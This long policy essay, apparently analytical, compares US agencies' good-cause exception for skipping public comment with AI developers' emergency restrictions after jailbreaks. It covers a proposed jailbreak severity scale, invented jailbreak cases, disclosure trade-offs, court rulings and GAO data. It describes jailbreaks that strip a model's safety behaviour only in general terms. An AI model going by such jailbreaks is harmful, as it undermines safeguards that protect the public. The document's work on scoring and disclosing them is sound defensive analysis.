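The worked example set t at zero, but a warning can itself do harm. If a developer announces that it will block certain requests next month, anyone who wants the answers has a reason to ask now. If the developer also explains what is wrong, they may learn how to ask. US agencies sometimes skip public comment for a similar reason. Software companies have the same problem. Anthropic points out that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report of a flaw or from the patch that fixes it.

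Only harm caused by the advance warning counts toward t. Once a block is in place, people can work out roughly what the developer was worried about, with or without notice. If a jailbreak is already widely shared online, an announcement adds little risk.

The size of t also depends on the chance that there is nothing to find. At a 10% chance that the danger is real, waiting for the broad classifier cost $4.8 million, so t would have to exceed $3.2 million to change the decision. Because tipped-off misusers would find something only one time in ten, notice would need to add more than $32 million of harm in the cases where the danger is real. That is more than half of the $60 million of harm the danger would already do in that month. Notice could add that much if almost nobody knows the technique, but this is much less likely if it says only that biology rules will tighten on the first of the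 month.

Security researchers have long argued that responsible disclosure of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers, and Anthropic agrees. The argument is weaker for a model that runs on the developer's computers. A hospital that hears about a flaw in its own software can install the patch, but a deployer can't repair the developer's classifier, so a description of the flaw is of little use to it. Deployers can use the date of the change and the kinds of request affected, and a notice limited to those would keep most of the benefit and much less of the risk. The developer could send the notice privately, but a message to thousands of customers won't stay private for long, and some recipients may be the people misusing the model.

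Other developers need the technical details more than deployers do. One company's public warning could expose every model with the same weakness, so t should include that harm too. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers share such information through trusted channels, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had just set up. According to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks.

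A restriction can also tip people off. O'Brien and colleagues mention that cybersecurity teams sometimes learn how to keep an attacker out by letting them carry on unaware for a while.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Developers will have to estimate p and h for each new jailbreak, and there will always be more. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. On June 30, 2026, as the Fable 5 shutdown was ending, Anthropic proposed a common system for scoring jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The system was modeled on CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

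The proposal has four parts. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available, including weaker AI models. Breadth is the number of different attack tasks it works for. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

In early July, Anthropic published a fuller draft, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it, for example if there is no quick fix or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Mitchell (2026)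 reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic's example of a CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

Two invented cases show how the scale works. In the first, thousands of people share a prompt that gets a model to recite lists of common passwords. It works every time and anyone can copy it, so it would get the highest scores for discoverability and ease. But a search engine will find the same lists, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The developer can fix it in the next scheduled update.

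In the second case, a researcher spends four months getting a model to find one unknown flaw in software that many hospitals use, and reports it privately. The capability gain is 4, the maximum, because the result would help even experts and the consequences could be severe. Breadth is zero because the technique works on a single flaw. Discoverability is also zero because the technique took months of specialist work and only a trusted researcher knows it. Ease is low because the method needs many skilled attempts. The total is not much higher than the capability score, but assessors could still raise the level. Anthropic lists a new critical flaw in widely used software as one of the grounds for doing so.

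The second jailbreak could get a high rating even though it probably isn't urgent. If nobody else is likely to find it this month, the expected harm during the notice period is small, and the main risk is that a careless announcement would point to it. The developer can tell the software's maker privately, take the time to build a narrow classifier, and give deployers a warning that doesn't reveal the technique. If the technique leaked, the jailbreak would become urgent that day.

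The score roughly matches part of the rule. Capability gain and breadth affect how much harm a jailbreak could do, while ease and discoverability affect how soon that harm could happen. But the score doesn't measure how much a restriction would burden deployers or how much of the harm it would prevent, so a developer could correctly rate a jailbreak as critical and still choose a bad response.

Severity can also fall without any change to the model. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before then would have given attackers something new, but finding it today gives them nothing because every scanner can detect it. The same reasoning should apply to emergency restrictions. If other companies' models can soon do what a developer has blocked, r falls towards zero while the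 block continues to burden deployers.

Anthropic said it would begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one already being used to devastate power grids or banks. It set no timetable for less severe jailbreaks. The rule doesn't require waiting for confirmation, because even a modest chance of harm on that scale would justify acting.

Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum took up the idea in November, proposing a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and how easy they are to deploy. OWASP, a software security non-profit, is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities that also covers problems such as tampered training data.

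Resilient Cyber is sceptical of severity scores on their own, because CVSS was a poor guide to which software flaws to repair first. It didn't account for whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or what the affected system could do. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has now stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS. Jailbreaks are similarly hard to score, because the same jailbreak is far less dangerous on a customer service chatbot than on a model that controls a company's servers.

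The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, another software score, comes closer to what the rule needs because it estimates the chance that someone will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that organisations using it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work that CVSS-based strategies require. A jailbreak version would be more useful to a developer deciding about notice than another severity scale. But the software score relies on extensive data about past attacks, so a jailbreak version would need a record of which jailbreaks people went on to misuse.

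### Where the rule breaks down

The arithmetic stops helping when the possible harm is enormous. If $1 trillion is at stake during the notice period and the broad classifier's other numbers stay the same, the developer should act if the chance of harm exceeds one in 100,000. Nobody can reliably tell a chance of one in 10,000 from one in a million for something that has never happened, so the answer depends on a guess. A developer that followed the rule literally could end up restricting its model over almost any rumour about pathogens. O'Brien and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms lead staff to stop treating alerts as emergencies, and that a shutdown can itself cause deaths in some industries.

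For catastrophic dangers, they recommend deciding in advance what evidence will trigger a response. One example is evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism that requires the same skills. The developer would then call an emergency meeting, keep the model running only for safety-critical customers, and move everyone else to the previous generation. Staff can check whether a trigger has been met instead of attempting an impossible estimate. Triggers work only for dangers that somebody anticipated, so the framework also lets people act when none has been met.

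For smaller harms, not knowing p matters less because the developer can often find out. If the chance in the earlier example is 20% and two days of testing would show whether the danger is real, imposing the broad classifier for the whole month without testing has an expected net benefit of $1.6 million. Testing first and imposing it only if the danger is real has an expected net benefit of about $7.4 million, because the developer avoids a costly mistake four times out of five. Switching the classifier on during the tests and lifting it if the alarm proves false is better still if a two-day false alarm costs deployers less than $800,000. These comparisons don't hold if two days are enough for somebody to obtain something irreversible.

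The hardest problem is that the developer estimates its own numbers. It has reasons to underestimate a danger, since it could lose money, customers and reputation by imposing a restriction while competitors carry on. It can also exaggerate a danger to justify a restriction that suits its business. It has little reason to measure L, because its contracts leave most of that loss with deployers. A company that trusts its classifier will also tend to put E close to zero.

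Its information may be incomplete too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that outside researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks they discover. Anthropic had announced a programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 about a month earlier, but that programme doesn't cover other companies' models.

A shared severity score helps only if someone other than the developer can check it. Resilient Cyber compares a scale owned by AI developers to software vendors rating their own flaws, and prefers one run by an independent body such as OWASP. Its author is a founding member of the OWASP project, though so are people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Independent scorers could improve the estimates of p and h, but they would know no more than the developer about how much a sudden block would harm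 a hospital supplier. The supplier would have to provide that estimate, and it could work it out before anyone needs it.

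## The three grounds on which an agency may skip public comment

To skip public comment under section 553(b)(B) of the Administrative Procedure Act, a US agency has to show, not just privately estimate, that comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Affected businesses can challenge its reasons in court.

Congress didn't define the three terms in the Act, and courts still rely on a 1947 Justice Department manual to interpret them. *Rethinking the Good Cause Exception to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Seidenfeld, 2023) explains how the manual separates them. Comment is impracticable if an emergency leaves no time for it. It is unnecessary if nobody would object, or if the rule is too trivial to justify the expense. It is contrary to the public interest if announcing the rule in advance would defeat its purpose.

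### Impracticable: the danger can't wait

ACUS uses a definition from case law, under which public comment is "impracticable" when the notice period would impede the "due and timely execution" of the agency's functions. In practice, this usually means that people could get hurt before the agency finishes reviewing comments.

Tour helicopters in Hawaii had seven accidents in the first nine months of 1994, and four people died. On September 26, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published an emergency rule without first inviting public comment. The rule barred tour aircraft from flying below 1,500 feet and required flotation gear either for the helicopter or for everyone on board. The operators sued, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against them in *Hawaii Helicopter Operators Association v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1995).

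The judges asked whether delay would do real harm, and the FAA had answered that in the rule. It listed 20 air tour accidents and 24 deaths since 1991, with the latest accident three weeks before the rule. It also explained that gentler measures weren't enough, because accidents had continued despite operators' voluntary precautions and the FAA's own inspections. The judges contrasted this with an earlier case in which the FAA had disallowed parachuting by letter without explaining the urgency, and the only known accident was two years old.

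The Hawaii rule also illustrates the harm from mistakes, which is E in the developer's comparison. The operators warned that a 1,500-foot minimum would cause crashes, because clouds are common at that height and pilots could no longer fly under them. Researchers at Johns Hopkins later studied 59 tour helicopter crashes from 1981 to 2008, according to Medical Xpress (2009). Crashes fell by 47% after the rule, but the deadliest kind, in which a pilot flies into the ground in bad weather, may have become more common, according to AVweb's *Safety Rules Increasing Some Accidents*. The researchers recommended dropping the minimum altitude. Almost 29 years after the rule, the FAA decided to let operators apply to fly lower to avoid unforecast weather, according to AIN's *FAA Moves To Improve Hawaii Air Tour Safety* (2023).

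Earlier comments might not have prevented the mistake. The FAA took comments until December 27, 1994, and federal accident investigators were among the critics, but the agency still extended the rule in 1997, as the Ninth Circuit noted in a later case. A before-and-after comparison also can't prove that the rule caused either change in the crashes.

The FAA had much less specific evidence in *Jifry v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2004), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agency rules. Jifry and Zarie were Saudi pilots who used American certificates to fly abroad. In August 2002, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), created after the September 11 attacks, told the FAA that the two men were security risks. The FAA revoked their certificates, and the pilots appealed. On January 17, 2003, an administrative judge ordered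 the agencies to let key witnesses give depositions by mid-February.

A week later, the agencies dropped that case and published new rules without taking comments first. The rules required the FAA to suspend any pilot whom the TSA named as a threat, and it suspended Jifry and Zarie the same day. The pilots argued that there was no emergency, because the FAA could already revoke a certificate immediately. The court replied that the FAA had not been required to use that power. It said the fear of further attacks gave the agencies good cause to make suspension automatic without waiting for comments.

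That reply is not very convincing. An optional power is enough to stop a dangerous pilot if the FAA is willing to use it, and the FAA had already used it against these two. Sixteen months had passed since the attacks, but in discussing good cause the court didn't ask why the agencies had time to draft the rules but not to hear comments. The judges read the classified intelligence, but they used it to decide whether the pilots were threats. The court's second reason for its decision was that striking down the rule wouldn't have helped the pilots, because Congress had since passed a law requiring the same automatic suspensions.

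The agency justified its rule for the Hawaii operators with a documented series of crashes, but it justified its rule for the Saudi pilots with a prediction. The court probably accepted this weaker evidence because the harm it feared was another hijacked aircraft.

### Unnecessary: nobody has anything to add

Comment is unnecessary when a rule is routine and has no real consequences for the industry or the public, or when the agency has no choice about what the rule contains. The Congressional Research Service cites *Friends of Animals v. Bernhardt* (2020) as an example. After a court found that the Interior Department had issued some rules without the proper procedure, the department withdrew them without taking comments, and the D.C. Circuit allowed this. The D.C. Circuit indicated that the department would have needed comments if the earlier court had found only part of a rule illegal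 and the department had wanted to abandon all of it.

An agency can easily assume that a small edit to a rule has a small effect. In 1998, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule for concrete and other porous surfaces on which people had spilled PCBs, toxic chemicals once common in electrical equipment. If more than 10 micrograms remained on each 100 square centimetres, the owner could keep using the surface only after cleaning, painting and marking it. A year later, the EPA removed that threshold without asking for comments, so the conditions depended only on the concentration of PCBs in the spilled liquid. The EPA explained in court that someone had misused WordPerfect's find-and-replace command while drafting the original rule.

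In *Utility Solid Waste Activities Group v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2001), the D.C. Circuit believed this explanation but still struck down the correction. The edit had greatly increased the number of regulated surfaces, because floors with only a trace of PCBs now appeared to need cleaning, painting and marking too. The electricity companies and General Electric, which brought the case, clearly had reason to comment on that change, so the EPA had to seek comment before correcting its mistake.

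The EPA tried to use the same ground again in the D.C. Circuit's *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012). In 2001, it had ordered makers of heavy diesel engines to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by 95% by 2010. Most spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a technology that met the standard. Navistar's engines used a different technology and fell short, so it kept selling them by using emission credits it had saved. In October 2011, it told the EPA that the credits would run out the following year.

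On January 31, 2012, the EPA issued an interim rule that let manufacturers sell engines emitting up to two and a half times the limit for a penalty of $1,919 per engine. Mack and Volvo, which had met the limit, sued. The EPA argued that comment was unnecessary because it had only put new numbers into an existing formula. The judges replied that the EPA first had to decide whether to offer the penalty at all, and that the competitors of Navistar, which had not met the limit, cared a great deal about that decision.

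The EPA also argued that it could skip comment because the rule was temporary. The court rejected this argument, as it had before, because an agency could otherwise avoid comment on almost any rule by calling it interim. AI developers will be tempted to argue the same thing, since they can describe nearly any restriction imposed overnight as temporary.

### Contrary to the public interest: the warning does the damage

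To use this ground, an agency has to show that holding a comment period would do harm, because the law presumes that comment is good for the public. It isn't enough for the agency to think its rule is good for the public and want it in force sooner. The EPA made roughly this mistake in the Navistar case when it wrote that skipping comment posed no risk to the public interest, and the D.C. Circuit said that the EPA had the question backwards.

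Seidenfeld's example is a rule that limits withdrawals to prevent a bank run. If the government announces the limit a month in advance, everyone has a reason to empty their account before it takes effect, and the announcement causes the run. Courts accepted a similar argument about American oil prices in the 1970s. If the government had announced a future price increase, producers could have held back oil until it took effect, which would have made the shortage worse. If it had announced a price freeze, producers might have rushed to raise prices first.

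The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission tried this argument in 1992 and lost. It had issued an interim rule requiring gas pipeline companies to give advance notice of construction. According to the D.C. Circuit opinion, the commission feared that companies would otherwise speed up their projects to avoid a final rule, damaging the environment. The judges observed, as the Congressional Research Service recounts, that a company can change a price quickly but plans a pipeline long in advance and needs time to build it. The commission had offered no evidence that companies could or would build faster, and the court wouldn't accept its expertise in its place.

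The Ninth Circuit added a limit in two asylum cases. The Department of Homeland Security said that advance notice of stricter rules would cause a surge in border crossings. The court found too little evidence of this and noted that advance notice will often, perhaps always, cause some temporary increase in whatever a rule is meant to restrict. If any increase justified skipping notice, agencies would seldom have to give it.

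An agency that makes this argument therefore needs evidence that people can act within the notice period, that they are likely to, and that the resulting harm would exceed that of the usual last-minute rush. The developer's comparison represents this harm as t. An AI model can answer thousands of requests in an hour, so its users are more like oil producers changing a price than companies building a pipeline. This addresses only whether users can act in time, and the developer would still need evidence that they are likely to.

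Courts often blur the public-interest ground with impracticability, and agencies often claim both. Seidenfeld thinks the overlap makes sense, because an emergency that can't wait for comments is also one in which waiting would harm the public. But the two grounds allow different amounts of warning. If the only problem is that a full comment period takes too long, the agency can still give people a day or a week. If the warning itself could cause the harm, for example by setting off a bank run, a day's warning may be as bad as a month's.

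### Why losing money is seldom enough

In the Navistar case, the EPA also relied on the harm to the company and its employees, customers and suppliers. The judges thought the EPA was rescuing one company from its own bad decision. They reasoned that almost every rule costs somebody money, so if such hardship were enough, an agency could skip comment whenever a manufacturer struggled to comply. The hardship was also less sudden than the EPA had suggested. The EPA had estimated that Navistar might have only three or four months of credits left, but the company was still using them seven months after it raised the alarm. In July 2012, a month after losing in court, Navistar said it would switch to its competitors' technology, according to FleetOwner's *EPA loses final legal battle over Navistar's EGR engines*.

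Economic harm has occasionally been enough to justify skipping public comment when it threatened a whole system and came as a surprise. The Congressional Research Service describes two such cases from the early 1980s, one about the finances of the health insurance programme for federal employees and the other about disruption to poultry producers that could have led to shortages or higher prices. In both, an unexpected court ruling had forced the agency to act quickly.

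The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had a more plausible financial emergency than Navistar's. It ran a fund that paid for captioned phone calls for people with hearing loss, and spending had risen sharply. One provider, Sorenson, gave its phones away with captions switched on, and the FCC suspected that people who didn't need captions were using them. In January 2013, it issued interim rules without taking comments. The rules required phones to arrive with captions switched off, and new users who had paid less than $75 for a phone needed a professional to certify their hearing loss.

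In *Sorenson Communications Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2014), the D.C. Circuit called the shortfall "hardly a crisis". The court didn't rule out that a financial calamity could justify skipping comment, but the FCC had said only that there "could be" too little money. The agency hadn't shown when the fund would run out, whether that would happen before a comment period could end, or why it couldn't borrow or temporarily raise phone companies' contributions.

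The FCC might have won if it had calculated when the fund would run out and given the court that date. A commissioner who partly dissented from the rules reported that the fund had collected $128 million for the year, spent $70 million in six months and faced obligations of $108 million to $159 million for the rest of the year. If the fund paid those obligations at an even rate, its remaining $58 million would have lasted roughly two to three months, but the FCC took seven months to replace the interim rules with final ones. The FCC would still have had to explain why it couldn't borrow.

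### Reasons in the rule

An agency can't rely on a reason it left out of the published rule, even a good one. In the Navistar case, the EPA's lawyers didn't address the right question about the public interest until they wrote a court brief. The D.C. Circuit said it couldn't consider an argument first made there, and that this one would have failed anyway. In the PCB case, the EPA never said which of the three grounds it was relying on, so the judges had to go through all of them.

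A general appeal to safety isn't enough either, because any agency with a safety mission could make one about any rule. The Congressional Research Service finds that courts usually want the agency to identify a specific harm that the ordinary procedure would cause, and to support it with facts it had gathered. This requirement also helps the people who have to comply. The Hawaii operators could check the FAA's list of accidents and argue about whether altitude had caused them, but the TSA's evidence against the Saudi pilots was classified, so they could only deny that they were threats. ACUS recommends that agencies invite comments on the finding of good cause as well as on the interim rule itself.

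An agency that has justified skipping public comment must still justify skipping the 30-day wait before a rule takes effect. The hospital firm would want time to warn its doctors about a new classifier even if the firm had no comments on it.

The Act doesn't require any of the three grounds for waiving the 30-day wait before a rule takes effect, so some courts weigh the need for immediate action against the fairness of giving people a reasonable time to prepare. In *Riverbend Farms v. Madigan*, the Ninth Circuit held that an agency had good cause to skip the 30 days but not to skip comment. Many courts don't distinguish between the two waivers, though, and agencies often give the same reasons for both.

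The FAA did the reverse in Hawaii, skipping comment but publishing the rule on September 26 and putting it into force on October 26. Another accident, this one nonfatal, happened two days before the rule took effect. The court didn't discuss why an urgent rule could wait a month. A likely explanation is that a full round of comments would have taken much longer and that operators needed time to buy flotation gear.

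### Four AI restrictions

The Act doesn't bind private AI developers, but they could use the same grounds to sort their own restrictions. The following four cases are invented.

In the first case, people on a public forum are sharing a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and the developer switches on a stricter classifier that night. A month's notice is impracticable because people could keep using the jailbreak in the meantime. The developer can still email the hospital firm an hour before the change, since an announcement would tell the forum's users almost nothing new. The developer should also say what its tests found and roughly how many accounts have used the jailbreak.

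Another developer plans to limit how many programs each account can scan for security flaws per day. There is no emergency, because few customers now scan enough to worry the developer. But when it announced a similar limit last year, some accounts ran a year's worth of scans in the week before the limit took effect and used the results in attacks. Notice would be contrary to the public interest, and last year's rush is the kind of evidence that the pipeline regulator lacked. If the developer were only guessing that customers might rush, it should give notice.

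In the third case, a copying error has removed one nerve agent from a list of examples in a developer's usage policy, and the developer puts it back. The general ban covered that agent all along and the classifier never stopped blocking it, so nothing changes for anyone and notice is unnecessary. If the same update also renames the refusal category "bio" as "biology", the developer needs to give notice of that change, however small, because it could break the hospital firm's software if the software looks for the old name.

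A fourth developer blocks all summaries of medical records on a Friday night because its insurer will raise its premium on Monday. The developer has known about the increase for four months. Nobody is in danger, and a warning wouldn't cause hospitals to do anything harmful. The hospital firm would certainly want to comment. The restriction meets none of the three grounds, and calling it temporary wouldn't change that. The developer could announce the block on Friday, pay the higher premium for a month, and then start the block.

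## How often agencies skip comment, and whether temporary rules end

A study that GAO completed in August 2026 covers how often agencies skip public comment and what becomes of interim rules that nobody takes to court. Court opinions don't show either, because courts rule only on the good cause claims that somebody challenges.

The auditors started with the more than 27,000 rules that federal agencies published between January 20, 2013 and January 20, 2025. Of these, 1,177 were major rules. Agencies labelled 128 of the major rules, about one in nine, interim or direct final and issued them without first publishing a proposal. Two analysts read the documents for each rule separately, and a third settled any disagreements.

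Twelve of the 128 were direct final rules. Eleven of these set energy standards for products such as dishwashers and pool pumps, and one withdrew permission to use partially hydrogenated oils in food. In every case, the agency decided that no comment justified withdrawing the rule.

The other 116 were interim rules, and agencies claimed good cause for 82 of them (71%). For most of the rest, agencies relied on a different exception in the Administrative Procedure Act or on a law that required them to skip comment. The auditors found no stated reason for five of the rules.

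Of the 82 rules that claimed good cause, 75 cited the public interest, 53 cited impracticability and 13 said comment was unnecessary. The last number is low because people usually have opinions about a rule that moves $100 million a year. It is hard to tell from the other two counts what kind of emergency the agencies faced, because 52 of the rules cited more than one ground.

GAO recorded what the agencies had written without judging whether their claims were justified, so its figures measure only how often agencies claimed urgency.

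### The pandemic peak

Agencies issued three to ten of these rules a year before the pandemic, then 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021. From 2023, the number returned to its earlier range. Fifty-five of the interim rules were responses to COVID-19, and 30 of those set the terms of the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent money to small businesses to cover wages. Congress had told the Small Business Administration to write the loan rules without the usual notice, so 14 of the 30 didn't claim good cause.

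This pattern is mildly reassuring because agencies skipped comment far more often during a real emergency and largely stopped when it ended. But they also claimed good cause for 41 of the 61 interim rules unrelated to COVID-19, almost as high a share as for the pandemic rules (41 of 55). The study period also ends just before a 2025 presidential order encouraged agencies to use good cause to repeal rules.

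Only 18 of the 55 pandemic rules (33%) included information on costs and benefits, compared with 93% of the interim rules issued before the emergency. The loan rules account for most of that gap. Without them, the figure is 18 of 25 (72%).

In one of the study's examples, agencies skipped comment to give insurers more time to prepare. In July 2021, several departments issued an interim rule to protect patients from surprise medical bills, under a law that would apply to insurance plans from January 2022. The departments admitted that they might have been able to finish a full round of comments by January, but insurers would then have received the final text too late to prepare for it. Skipping comment gave insurers almost six months with a finished rule. The hospital firm might well make the same choice, because a month to adapt to a new classifier could be more useful to it than a month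 to comment on a draft that takes effect the day after comments close.

### Why the older totals don't match

GAO had counted rules issued without proposals twice before, in 1998 and 2012. Together, the three reports seem to show that the practice doubled and then fell sharply.

| | GAO, 1998 | GAO, 2012 | GAO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1997 | 2003–2010 | January 2013–January 2025 |
| Major rules published | 61 | 568 | 1,177 |
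| What counted | Any rule without a proposal | Any rule at least partly without a proposal | Only rules labelled interim or direct final |
| Share of major rules | 18% | About 35% | 11% |

Most of the apparent collapse comes from a change in what the auditors counted. In the 2012 sample, agencies used 109 different terms for rules issued without a proposal. A "final rule, request for comments" works the same way as an interim rule, but a search by label can miss it. Agencies also issued many major rules without proposing them first or calling them interim.

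GAO estimated in 2012 that 47% of the major rules without proposals were interim rules, or about 16% of all major rules. From 2013 to 2025, interim rules made up just under 10% of major rules, even with the pandemic included. Agencies therefore probably use interim rules for a smaller share of major rules than they once did, but the comparison is rough because the earlier number comes from a sample and the two reports defined their groups differently.

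The same problem affects a comparison that makes agencies look better. The 2026 study found that agencies asked for comments on 99% of the interim rules, compared with 63% of major rules without proposals in the 2012 report. The auditors almost guaranteed a figure near 100% by selecting rules labeled interim, because asking for comments is what makes a rule interim.

### Emergencies, deadlines and habits

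The word "emergency" describes only a minority of these rules. When GAO looked closely at 92 major rules that had claimed good cause between 2003 and 2010, the agency was responding to an emergency in 19. In 36, Congress had set a deadline that the agency said left no time for comments, and in 31 a law had already fixed what the rule would contain. (Some rules fell into more than one group.)

A deadline set by Congress can be a good reason to hurry, but it is a poor one when the agency has already missed it. In 1998, GAO described a rule issued without comments on February 26, 1998, because of a deadline of January 1, 1997. The agency didn't explain why, after 14 months, it couldn't take one or two more to get comments. Another agency skipped comment on a disaster assistance rule because "major disasters continue to occur", though it had identified the problems it was fixing one to two years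 earlier. A third said delay would be contrary to the public interest because its rule would make travel to and from Slovenia easier, but any agency could make the same kind of argument for a rule it favors.

These findings most strongly suggest abuse, because the agencies' explanations don't show why they had to act before hearing comments. They are examples, however, and the auditors thought most of the explanations they read in 1998 were clear. The same report also describes agencies acting quickly against fruit flies spreading through Florida and Los Angeles, and against oxygen generators carried as cargo on passenger planes.

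Skipping the proposal can also free an agency from a duty unrelated to speed. Under the Regulatory Flexibility Act, an agency that must publish a proposal generally has to analyse how the rule would affect small businesses. Agencies that skip the proposal are exempt from this requirement, and some gave that as their reason for omitting the analysis.

Some urgency is also predictable. The 2026 study lists two interim rules from the Department of Veterans Affairs on what veterans would pay for medication. The department published the rule for 2014 on December 30, 2013, and the rule for 2015 in October 2014. It claimed good cause both times. It may have had a sound reason in each case, but it knew in advance when each year would begin.

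### Airworthiness directives

The FAA's airworthiness directives are the best example of agencies skipping comment quickly, often and for good reason. A directive orders owners to inspect, repair or stop flying a type of aircraft that has an unsafe fault. GAO found that the FAA issued a number of them in 1997 without first publishing proposals. One required owners of a Eurocopter helicopter model to replace a part in the main gearbox after reports of fatigue cracks.

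On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. The next day, the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel pending inspection. It approved an inspection method later that month, and airlines started flying the aircraft again.

These directives are easier to defend than the Slovenia rule. Each one names a particular part on a particular aircraft, is based on reports of an actual fault, and makes clear what the owner must do to comply. The FAA also doesn't treat every fault as an emergency. In other cases it published a proposal first, which makes it more believable when it says it can't wait.

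A directive can also be reasonable without an expiry date. One that requires removing a cracked gearbox part, for example, has no reason to lapse after a year. Permanence is a problem mainly when an agency acted on uncertain evidence and later evidence could change its decision, or when it could have found a less burdensome fix with more time.

### One agency over twenty years

Government-wide totals combine rules like the gearbox directive with rules that reshape an industry. In *Preliminary Injunctive Regulation* (2016), law professor Lin tried to separate the two kinds for the EPA. Lin searched the Federal Register for rules from 1994 to 2014 in which the EPA claimed good cause, and sorted them by what they did.

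He found 874. Well over half made no substantive change and only updated an address, fixed a typing error or extended a date. Most of the others wrote a court ruling or an act of Congress into the regulations, or corrected an earlier rule. Only 16, fewer than 2%, made a significant change of the EPA's own. They included a ban on two refrigerants after new toxicity data, and a rule that freed up ships and equipment two months after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded.

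Lin saw no evidence of abuse and concluded that the EPA used the exception too little. He wants agencies to use it for "urgencies", his term for fast-moving problems that aren't yet emergencies, such as a new technology that could become hard to regulate once an industry has grown up around it. Babette Boliek, another law professor, had reached the opposite view. She found that good cause claims rose sharply across the government between 1999 and 2001 and appeared in about a tenth of rulemakings after that, a trend she called "troubling". Lin replied that an increase in claims doesn't prove that agencies overuse the exception.

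Lin is right about that, and his count is a good reason not to treat every good cause claim as a way to avoid public comment. It is less convincing as proof of the EPA's restraint, because he sorted the rules using the agency's own explanations and considered corrections unlikely to hide abuse. The EPA had described its far-reaching 1999 change to the PCB rules as a correction. The 16 significant rules also include the 2012 penalty for Navistar's engines, which the D.C. Circuit struck down.

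The EPA may not be typical. It published proposals for all 30 of the major rules it issued from 2003 to 2010, while agencies in general skipped them for about a third of their major rules. Lin thinks the EPA is careful partly because industry and Congress watch it closely. An agency or company with less attentive critics might be less careful.

One of Lin's cases could support either side. By 2011, oil companies had drilled so many wells on the Fort Berthold reservation in North Dakota that fumes from the wells had become a health hazard. The EPA reached one-year agreements with the operators to control the fumes, and planned to issue each operator a permit before its agreement expired. But it received hundreds of applications and couldn't keep up, so in August 2012 it issued an interim rule instead. The urgency was real, because by then the EPA had to either disrupt the wells or let the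 fumes return. But it had known for a year when the agreements would expire, and could have proposed a general rule as a backup.

### Interim rules that never become final

Seidenfeld describes an interim rule as, in effect, a commitment to reconsider.

Agencies asked for comments on 115 of the 116 interim rules in the 2026 study and received them on 109, with totals ranging from one to more than 120,000 per rule. They replaced 52 of the rules with final versions and discussed the comments in 49 of those. GAO found no later final rule for the other 64 (55%).

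Earlier researchers found much the same. In the 1990s, the law professor Michael Asimow checked the interim rules from three calendar quarters before 1997 and found that agencies had never finalised 46%, 42% and 53% of them. His figures appear in *Interim Final Rules*, published in December 2020 by the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank that generally favours lighter regulation. The think tank also examined 1,392 interim rules that the White House had reviewed as significant since late 1993, and found that agencies had not replaced 852 of them, or 61%.

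The think tank concludes that agencies treat interim rules as a workaround, and its leaning matters more for that conclusion than for the count. Two of its findings support the conclusion. Rules from the 1990s were no more likely to have been replaced than newer ones, so the agencies weren't simply working through a backlog. And of the 82 significant interim rules that agencies completed in 2001, only 26 came after the September 11 attacks, roughly what one would expect if the attacks had made no difference. The new administration may have wanted quick results, or the old one may have been rushing to finish.

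It also describes a November 2020 rule that tied Medicare payments for 50 drugs to the lowest prices in comparable countries. The administration presented the rule as an emergency response to the pandemic. But a version of it had already spent five months under White House review as an ordinary proposal, and the administration made it an emergency rule only after the president had lost the election.

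But a rule without a final version may no longer have any effect. The Paycheck Protection Program has ended, and the rule on veterans' 2014 medication costs stopped mattering in 2015. Herz (2024), in *Comment from Senior Fellow Michael E. Herz on Public Engagement*, argues that even asking for comments may not be worth the trouble for rules like a season's catch limits for a particular fishery. The American Action Forum describes the 852 rules it counted as remaining "in place", but its method shows only that no later rule appeared under the same tracking number.

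The 30 loan rules alone could have raised the 2026 figure substantially. GAO doesn't say how many of them were finalised. If none were, 34 of the other 86 interim rules lacked a final version, which is 40% instead of 55%.

The missing final rules fit both explanations, that some agencies had nothing left to decide and that others did not want to reopen a rule that already bound everyone. The counts do show that nothing forces an agency to issue a final rule. Squillace (2024) notes in *Best Practices for Agency Use of the Good Cause Exemption for Rulemaking* that a White House office is supposed to check that agencies publish their final rules on time, but that agencies often don't.

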